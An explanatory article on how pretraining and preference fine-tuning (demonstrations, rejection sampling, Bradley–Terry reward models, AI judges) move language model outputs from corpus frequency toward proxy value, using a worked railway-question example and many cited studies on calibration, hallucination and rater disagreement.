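# How preference fine-tuning shifts language model output distributions toward proxy value

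## Corpus frequency, proxy value and true value

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters again, on far less data, to make the output more useful to people who type in questions and requests. Nobody can measure usefulness directly at that scale, so fine-tuning relies on a proxy: a contractor's example answer, a rater's choice between two answers, or an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches. Fine-tuning moves probability away from what is common in the pretraining text and toward what does well on the proxy. Whether the answers also become more useful depends on how closely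 the proxy tracks usefulness.

### What a base model's probabilities estimate

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at around ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. For a given context, the network computes a number called a logit for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

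The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each come out at about 0.00003, so the probability of one exact string is rarely of interest. It is more informative to add up the probabilities of all the strings that amount to the same answer ("Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris"), as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, did.

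Pretraining scores the model at each position by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average of these scores, which is called the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a context occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed 70 times by one token and 30 times by another. If the model gives the first token probability $q$ and the second $1-q$, its average loss is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$. This is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that gives the more common token a probability of 0.99 has a higher loss of 1.39. The loss does not depend on which token made the sentence true or helpful.

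The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts the same point in general form. It compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, a model might give "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each before some further training, and 0.9 and 0.1 after it. If $P$ is the new distribution and $Q$ is the old one, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive for all others, but it depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

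Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the training text plus the KL divergence between the text and the model, with the text as $P$. In the example above, the entropy is 0.61, the loss at the best setting, and the other 0.78 of the overconfident model's loss is its KL divergence. Changing the model doesn't change the entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) extends this to imperfect models: if no competing model can improve on a model's expected loss by more than some margin, none can improve on its KL divergence from the training distribution by more than that margin. Because the text is $P$, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for something that occurs in the text approaches zero, so the model has to keep some probability on everything people write, including their mistakes.

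A base model has had only this training. Its probabilities estimate corpus frequency, which is how often a continuation would follow a given context in the training text. This frequency is hypothetical for most prompts, because they never occur in the corpus. Raw counts would give every new sentence a probability of zero, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Aboulalaâ explains that a network avoids this problem by mapping contexts with similar continuations to nearby internal vectors, so what it learns from one context carries over to others. For an unfamiliar prompt, corpus frequency is therefore an extrapolation from similar text.

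Decent evidence supports the extrapolation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, with between roughly half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics questions. They drew 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning were nearly all well calibrated. When about 70% of their replies agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones. The proposed explanation is that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its loss by simply shifting probability, and pretraining is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. The equivalence between calibration and the absence of easy improvements has been proven, but the claim that pretraining finds these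 improvements is a plausible assumption. When the base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated, and their accuracy was higher than their confidence.

### Frequent continuations that are of no use

Each prompt in those experiments contained five worked examples, which make an answer the natural continuation. Without examples, another question is also a likely continuation, because questions on the web appear in quizzes, exam papers and lists, where one question often follows another.

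*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes samples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, continues a prompt instead of doing what it asks. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its lists, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and did not choose between them. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments in French. Given a definition of "serendipity" and an instruction to use the word in a sentence, it wrote three new definitions, two of them followed by the same instruction. Ouyang and colleagues selected the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select the outputs, and they noted that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time. They attributed the behavior to GPT-3's training objective, which was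 to predict the next token of a web page rather than to follow a user's instructions.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a milder example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were text on a random web page. More generally, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models tend to repeat the question, add further questions, supply surrounding context, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully.

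A frequent continuation can also be a false answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The paper contrasts this with GPT-3's failure to multiply 1241 by 123, where the model has not learned the pattern well enough. Better prediction of the training text should reduce errors like the multiplication one but make imitative falsehoods more likely. On the paper's 817 questions, the best model was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person, and within most model families the largest model did worst. The models date from 2021 or earlier, and the question set was partly adversarial, because Lin, Hilton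 and Evans filtered one batch of 437 questions to remove those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. The result is therefore better evidence that imitative falsehoods exist than of how common they are.

This does not contradict the calibration results. High probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it, but on an ordinary trivia set the answer people write most often is usually right. TruthfulQA collects questions where it often is not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate of base models, which implies that a model that never errs cannot be calibrated in the relevant sense. The paper treats both the calibration and the errors as natural consequences of cross-entropy training.

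### Proxy value and true value

The true value of an answer is how well it serves the purpose of the task, whether or not anyone measures it. Its proxy value is the measurable score that training raises. The gap between them predates language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. A designer could write a simple formula that roughly captures a clean table from the robot's sensor readings, but the robot could then score well without doing what anybody wanted. The paper proposes learning the score from human judgments instead. This helps with goals that people can recognise but cannot write down, though a learned score is still a proxy.

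Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged several ways their proxy could be wrong. The raters who compared answers had not written the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. Two raters agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. Raters prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers "really care about". The proxy therefore departed from the stated goal by design, even without rater error.

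The proxy is still useful. Raters preferred the answers of the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and on tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the fine-tuned models made things up about half as often (21% against 41%). An answer that responds to the question has a higher true value than a list of further questions, and almost any rater will prefer it. The proxy becomes unreliable when raters cannot tell which answer has the higher true value.

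Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns to predict example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model that gives any answer a single score, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer passes a test. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) writes RLHF and verifiable-reward training as one objective with two sources of reward. Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of learning a reward from human comparisons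 and then training against it, which they applied to Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues, building on earlier work on summarization, used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and can be thought of as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

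Developers usually keep the model close to its starting point, the reference model, while they raise the proxy. The reference model is often the output of supervised fine-tuning. They measure drift by KL divergence with the trained model as $P$ and the reference model as $Q$, which reverses the order in pretraining, where the model being trained is $Q$. A weight called β sets how heavily each nat of drift is penalized, and so how strongly the reward can reweight the reference model's answers. The chain rule applies here too, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that the divergence over whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the trained model writes. An average shift of 0.02 nats per token is hardly visible at any one position but adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens.

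Preference training makes a model's probabilities a poorer guide to corpus frequency, and often to correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%.

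### One question, four outputs

The later calculations use a small example with invented numbers. Someone asks what year a minor provincial railway opened, a question with a definite answer that a rater cannot easily check. In this example, the model can produce only four outputs, each representing all the strings with the same meaning.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Probability × value |
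|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and bare | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| B: correct and explained | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| C: detailed, confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| D: no answer, more quiz questions | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to the base model's expected true value, 0.31. A model that always gave B would reach 1.0. Of the 0.69 difference, D accounts for 0.60, C for 0.05, and the lack of an explanation in A for 0.04. Most of the initial room for improvement therefore lies in getting the model to answer at all, and any rater can easily tell D from an answer. C reduces expected true value only slightly as long as its probability stays at 0.05. But a rater who cannot check the year can judge C only by its detail and confident tone, and if C ends up with a higher reward score than B, training will increase C's probability.

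## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that someone considers worth imitating. As *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, developers use the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The difference is that they train on far less text, which somebody chose.

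### One training step

Suppose the prompt is the railway question and a contractor has written "It opened in 1874." The software runs the model on the prompt and the answer together and adds up the losses on the answer's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The prompt $x$ serves as context, but its own tokens add nothing to the loss.

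At each position the loss is $-z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the demonstrated token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives the gradient from this form. The first term contributes −1 for the demonstrated token and the second contributes $p_k$, the predicted probability, for every token $k$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the demonstrated token,} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

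Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. The demonstrated token's logit goes up, and every other logit goes down in proportion to its own token's probability, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) notes. The logits of the most likely alternatives therefore fall the most.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "It" as the first token of the reply, 0.6 to a token that would begin another quiz question, and 0.2 to a third token. The derivatives are −0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting them directly from the logits would raise the probability of "It" to 0.47 and lower that of the quiz token to 0.35. Training instead changes the parameters that produce the logits, so one step also shifts the model's predictions in similar contexts. This is why a few thousand demonstrations can change replies to prompts that don't appear in them.

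For a single demonstration, the loss is lowest when the demonstrated token has a probability of 1. But *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) observes that this token is rarely the only valid one, and warns that strict imitation can amplify noise and make the model overconfident. Across many demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning fits the token frequencies in the demonstrations, just as pretraining fits those in the corpus. If 70% of the answers in some context begin with a given token, the average derivative for that token is $p - 0.7$, which is zero at $p = 0.7$.

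The loss doesn't measure truth here either, so the proxy depends on who writes the demonstrations and which ones are kept. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) described their choices in detail in *LIMA*. They assembled 1,000 examples, including 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They took the top answer to a Stack Exchange question if it scored at least 10, and discarded answers that were under 1,200 characters, over 4,096 characters or written in the first person. They picked Reddit stories by hand because upvotes on Reddit often go to jokes. A model that fits these examples learns to write long, impersonal answers, as well as the kind that users rate highly.

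The selection did help in a separate test on a smaller model. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers led to a score about half a point higher on a six-point scale than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the outputs, so this is also a proxy measurement.

### Filtering the model's own answers

Developers can also use a model's own answers as demonstrations. In filtered fine-tuning, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they sample several answers to each prompt and train on the ones that score well. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines the version for mathematics, where the filter keeps solutions with a correct final answer. Song (2026) argues in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that how developers generate, judge and select answers shapes the result as much as the training objective does.

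Suppose a filter keeps any response that answers the railway question. It removes D, the list of further quiz questions, and keeps A, B and C, which have a combined base probability of 0.40. A model that fits the remaining responses exactly gives each one its base probability divided by 0.40. The last column of the table shows a stricter filter that also requires an explanation.

| Output | Base model | Must answer | Must answer and explain |
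|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and bare | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: correct and explained | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| C: detailed, confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| D: more quiz questions | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected true value | 0.31 | 0.775 | 0.75 |

The first filter more than doubles the expected true value. It also raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.125, because it does not check the year. Running it again would change nothing, because every remaining answer already passes. The stricter filter selects for something raters like, but it slightly lowers the expected true value because the bare answers it removes were all correct.

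Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the model's answers is correct and the filter passes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the wrong ones, the share is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

In the railway example, $\alpha$ is 0.35 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05/0.65, or 0.077, so the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is again 0.125. On a harder question with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and the same filter, 59% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Drawing more samples to find an acceptable answer to a hard question therefore adds more errors.

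Rao and colleagues checked this on mathematics problems by asking human experts to re-examine solutions that had passed an automatic check. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions where two attempts were enough to produce an accepted one, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language model judges rejected only 24.4% and 12.6% of the last group. The experiment used repeated rounds of DPO, but filtered fine-tuning relies on the same kind of check. A particular worry in mathematics is that faulty reasoning can reach the right number by luck.

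Some developers add a second filter for this reason. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for physical-world agents, describes a pipeline that checks final answers and then favors questions on which the surviving samples agree, using agreement as a proxy for reliable reasoning. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, often fails on some problems, giving nearly the same wrong answer each time. Any verbal habit that a filter doesn't check for also passes into the new training data.

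Fine-tuning on demonstrations lowers the probability of whatever they leave out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes an idealized model with one old behavior and one new one. If the two never overlap and the training data contain only the new one, the loss includes a term $\ln \frac{1}{1-w}$, where $w$ is the probability still on the old behavior. For D, with $w$ at 0.60, this term is 0.92 nats, and it reaches zero only when D's probability does. If old samples make up 10% of the data, the optimum moves to $w = 0.1$. The same mathematics applies to useful behavior that the demonstrations omit.

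### Whether fine-tuning only selects a format

In the railway example, filtering redistributes probability among answers the model could already produce. Zhou and colleagues proposed that alignment training in general works much like this. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

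They tested the idea by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on their 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. Crowd workers judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to answers from a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The result was striking in 2023, but crowd preferences are a weak test of knowledge, because a fluent answer in the right format can win even if it is wrong.

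*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test by measuring how many bits a program needs to reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. Half a kilobyte is far too little to teach arithmetic and reading, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. But the shortest programs were mostly prompts containing a few examples, so the result is better evidence of what pretraining leaves in a model than of what fine-tuning does to it.

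Gaining the last few points of accuracy can require much larger programs. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. Critics of the hypothesis had already found that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues account for this by defining the hypothesis relative to a target score, so that it holds to a degree instead of being simply true or false.

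Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what retraining the model's output layer can achieve, and finds that reasoning tasks require more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method gives neither short programs nor high accuracy, and that there is no reason to restrict the term to one layer.

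Training on wrong demonstrations separates the effect of format from that of content more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted the kinds of mistake that a one-billion-parameter model makes into worked GSM8K solutions, leaving the layout intact. Accuracy within two attempts fell from 43.61% with clean demonstrations to an average of 13.80% when every demonstration was corrupt. The model learned the errors as well as the layout, since the mistakes would have hardly affected accuracy if fine-tuning selected only a format.

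Reinforcement learning with a check on the final answer then brought accuracy back to about 60%, whatever the quality of the demonstrations. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was 35.00% with no demonstrations, 60.71% with a full set of correct solutions, and 69.30% with just eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums. The format of the demonstrations therefore seems to be what matters in preparing a model for reinforcement learning. The 69.30% figure looks unreliable, though, because eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%, and there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better.

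The result may not hold for less familiar tasks. *Co-PatcheR* (2025), which trains small models to repair software, reports that demonstrations with wrong answers harmed performance. It suggests that pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics but little software patching, so a small model must also learn the content from the demonstrations. On balance, the evidence favors a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which fine-tuning mostly draws on existing abilities when pretraining covered the task well but can still teach content, including false content.

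### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can also do harm if it contains a fact that the model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short factual questions. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

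The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when test accuracy usually peaked, it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown examples had done little to reduce accuracy. After 50 passes it had fitted all the examples. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end of training. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With a natural mix of facts, overall accuracy fell much less, from 43.5% to 41.8%. Removing the unknown examples prevented most of the late decline, so the number of passes was not the main cause.

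One explanation, proposed before the experiment, is that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for. In the railway example, the base model gives the correct year a total probability of 0.35, so a demonstration draws on something the model has learned. If the model has never encountered the railway, an equally careful demonstration still trains it to produce a year. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that fits this account. One study found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the training answers to other unfamiliar questions. Another found that the tokens of newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes hallucination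 worse. A demonstration's true value as an answer is therefore an imperfect guide to its value as training data, which also depends on what the model already knows.

### Narrower or wider variety

Because the loss rewards matching frequencies, it doesn't inherently favor repetitive answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If people choose between two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the collision probability is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 0.58. For a model that gives those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.82. The ratio of model to target is 1.41, and any ratio above 1 means the model varies less than the people it imitates. In the railway example, the first filter leaves fewer possible outputs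 but removes the most common one, so variety rises slightly and the collision probability falls from 0.425 to 0.406.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. All four models were already instruction-tuned, so their initial variety is not that of base models. Three started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to as much as 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1.

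For programming problems, the study compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models varying more than human programmers and two varying less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four medians closer to 1.

The study also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$, where $P$ is the target distribution and $Q$ the model. For example, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1. The bound is useful for a choice among survey options but usually not for long answers, because divergence adds up over tokens and a bound above 1 is trivially true.

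The favorable results also depend on how varied the training data is. The survey data recorded the spread of opinion in a population, and the programming data contained many people's solutions to each problem. Demonstrations for a general assistant are usually less varied. Zhou and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave their answers a uniform style, so even a model that perfectly matched the variety of that corpus would write in a single style.

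## How human comparisons become a reward score

A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer, but not how much better that answer is than the alternatives. Comparisons provide some of that information and take less work, because people only have to read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually a language model retrained to output a score instead of token probabilities.

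### From a choice to a score

Suppose a rater reads B and C, the two fuller answers to the railway question, and picks C. The training data contain the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason or how strongly the rater felt. To connect such records with scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

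$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right).$$

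If B and C both start with a score of 0, the loss is 0.69. Its derivative is −0.5 with respect to C's score and 0.5 with respect to B's, so a training step pushes C's score up and B's down with equal force. That force always equals the probability the model had given to B being chosen. It would be 0.12 if C already led by 2 and 0.88 if C trailed by 2, so choices to which the model had given a lower probability have more effect.

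When another rater picks B, training raises B's score and lowers C's. If 62% of raters pick C, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_C - r_B) = 0.62$, a gap of about 0.5. The gaps between scores therefore estimate how often raters choose one answer over another, much as a base model's probabilities estimate corpus frequency. If every rater picks the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a single solution.

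### Rewards for the railway answers

The running example uses these proxy rewards from here on.

| Output | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and bare | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B: correct and explained | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C: detailed, confident and wrong | 0 | 2.5 |
| D: no answer, more quiz questions | 0 | −1.0 |

62% of raters prefer C to B, 73% prefer B to A, and 88% prefer A to D. These three percentages determine every gap in the table, so they also imply results for pairs that nobody compared. For example, C leads A by 1.5, so 82% should prefer C. The reward model can therefore rank many answers from relatively few comparisons, but this relies on preferences combining in this way, and real raters might not be so consistent.

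Adding 100 to all four rewards wouldn't change any of the predicted choices, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. The comparisons therefore determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. D's negative score doesn't mean that D is harmful or worse than no answer, and C's reward of 2.5 doesn't mean that C is better than an answer to a different prompt with a reward of 1.0.

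The gap between two scores measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. B scores 1.0 higher than A, though its true value is only 0.2 higher, because most raters notice a missing explanation and like having one. C scores 0.5 higher than B even though it is worthless, because raters cannot see its error. More comparisons by the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of how often they choose C over B, which is 62% of the time. Even if the language model underneath the reward model learned the correct year in pretraining, that knowledge may not help, since the loss is lowest when the scores predict what raters choose.

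### When raters want different things

Raters who all want the right year can still misjudge C. Raters can also disagree because they want different things, and the data seldom record what each rater wanted. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a lapse of attention.

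They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. For example, suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one third, while 40% rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one third.

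| Answer | Win rates against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against medium, 60% against long | 60% |
| Medium | 40% against short, 100% against long | 70% |
| Long | 40% against short, 0% against medium | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the medium answer first, about 0.3 above the short one. They therefore predict that 58% of raters prefer the medium answer to the short one, but only 40% do. If developers had left out the long answer, the short one would have ranked first. An answer's score therefore depends on which other answers raters saw.

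The majority could also get the result it wants by misreporting its preferences. If its members claimed to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive to misreport as a known weakness of the Borda count.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of choices favor the answer without it, and the reward model scores that answer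 1.39 higher. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, the average would be −0.6 and leaving the information out would be right, yet the choices would be the same. This example gives the intuition for another of the paper's theorems, that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Not all disagreement is harmful. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Giving less weight to intense preferences can be an advantage, since a small group's most extreme wishes may be dangerous to satisfy. The problem is most serious when disagreement follows a division between groups or goals.

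In one widely used dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and another on the whole dataset, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

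They then trained a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This penalizes answers that one group of comparisons favors and the other does not. The method reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The test measured which answers the reward model ranked higher, and did not include training an assistant with that model.

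### Candidate answers that are too alike

Raters can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Developers usually draw these answers independently from one or more language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of people who write to a chatbot about a loss. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the models nearly always write secular replies, the comparisons contain almost no information about this difference.

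Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each, three of them selected to represent opposite values and a middle position. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and found that the English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the fourth answer, a standard reply from a Llama model, so it may overstate how dissatisfied people are with typical replies.

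Only 15% of sets of four independently drawn answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasized security. Raising the randomness of sampling did not reliably help, because different wording can express the same values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

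Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn a preference from each kind of data. An AI judge replaced the raters and always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. When the candidates were drawn independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only about as often as chance. They won roughly 70–90% of the time after training on deliberately varied candidates. The same judge labeled the data and scored the results, which is reasonable because only the candidates changed between conditions. The experiments did not fit a separate reward model, but one trained on comparisons of independently drawn candidates would lack the same information.

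The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement instead of inferring it from pooled choices.

### How accurate reward models and AI judges are

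Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models instructed to compare or grade answers. AI judges are cheaper, and Song notes that people often disagree too much on complex reasoning and programming tasks to provide a reliable signal. But they tend to prefer the answer they read first and answers from their own model family.

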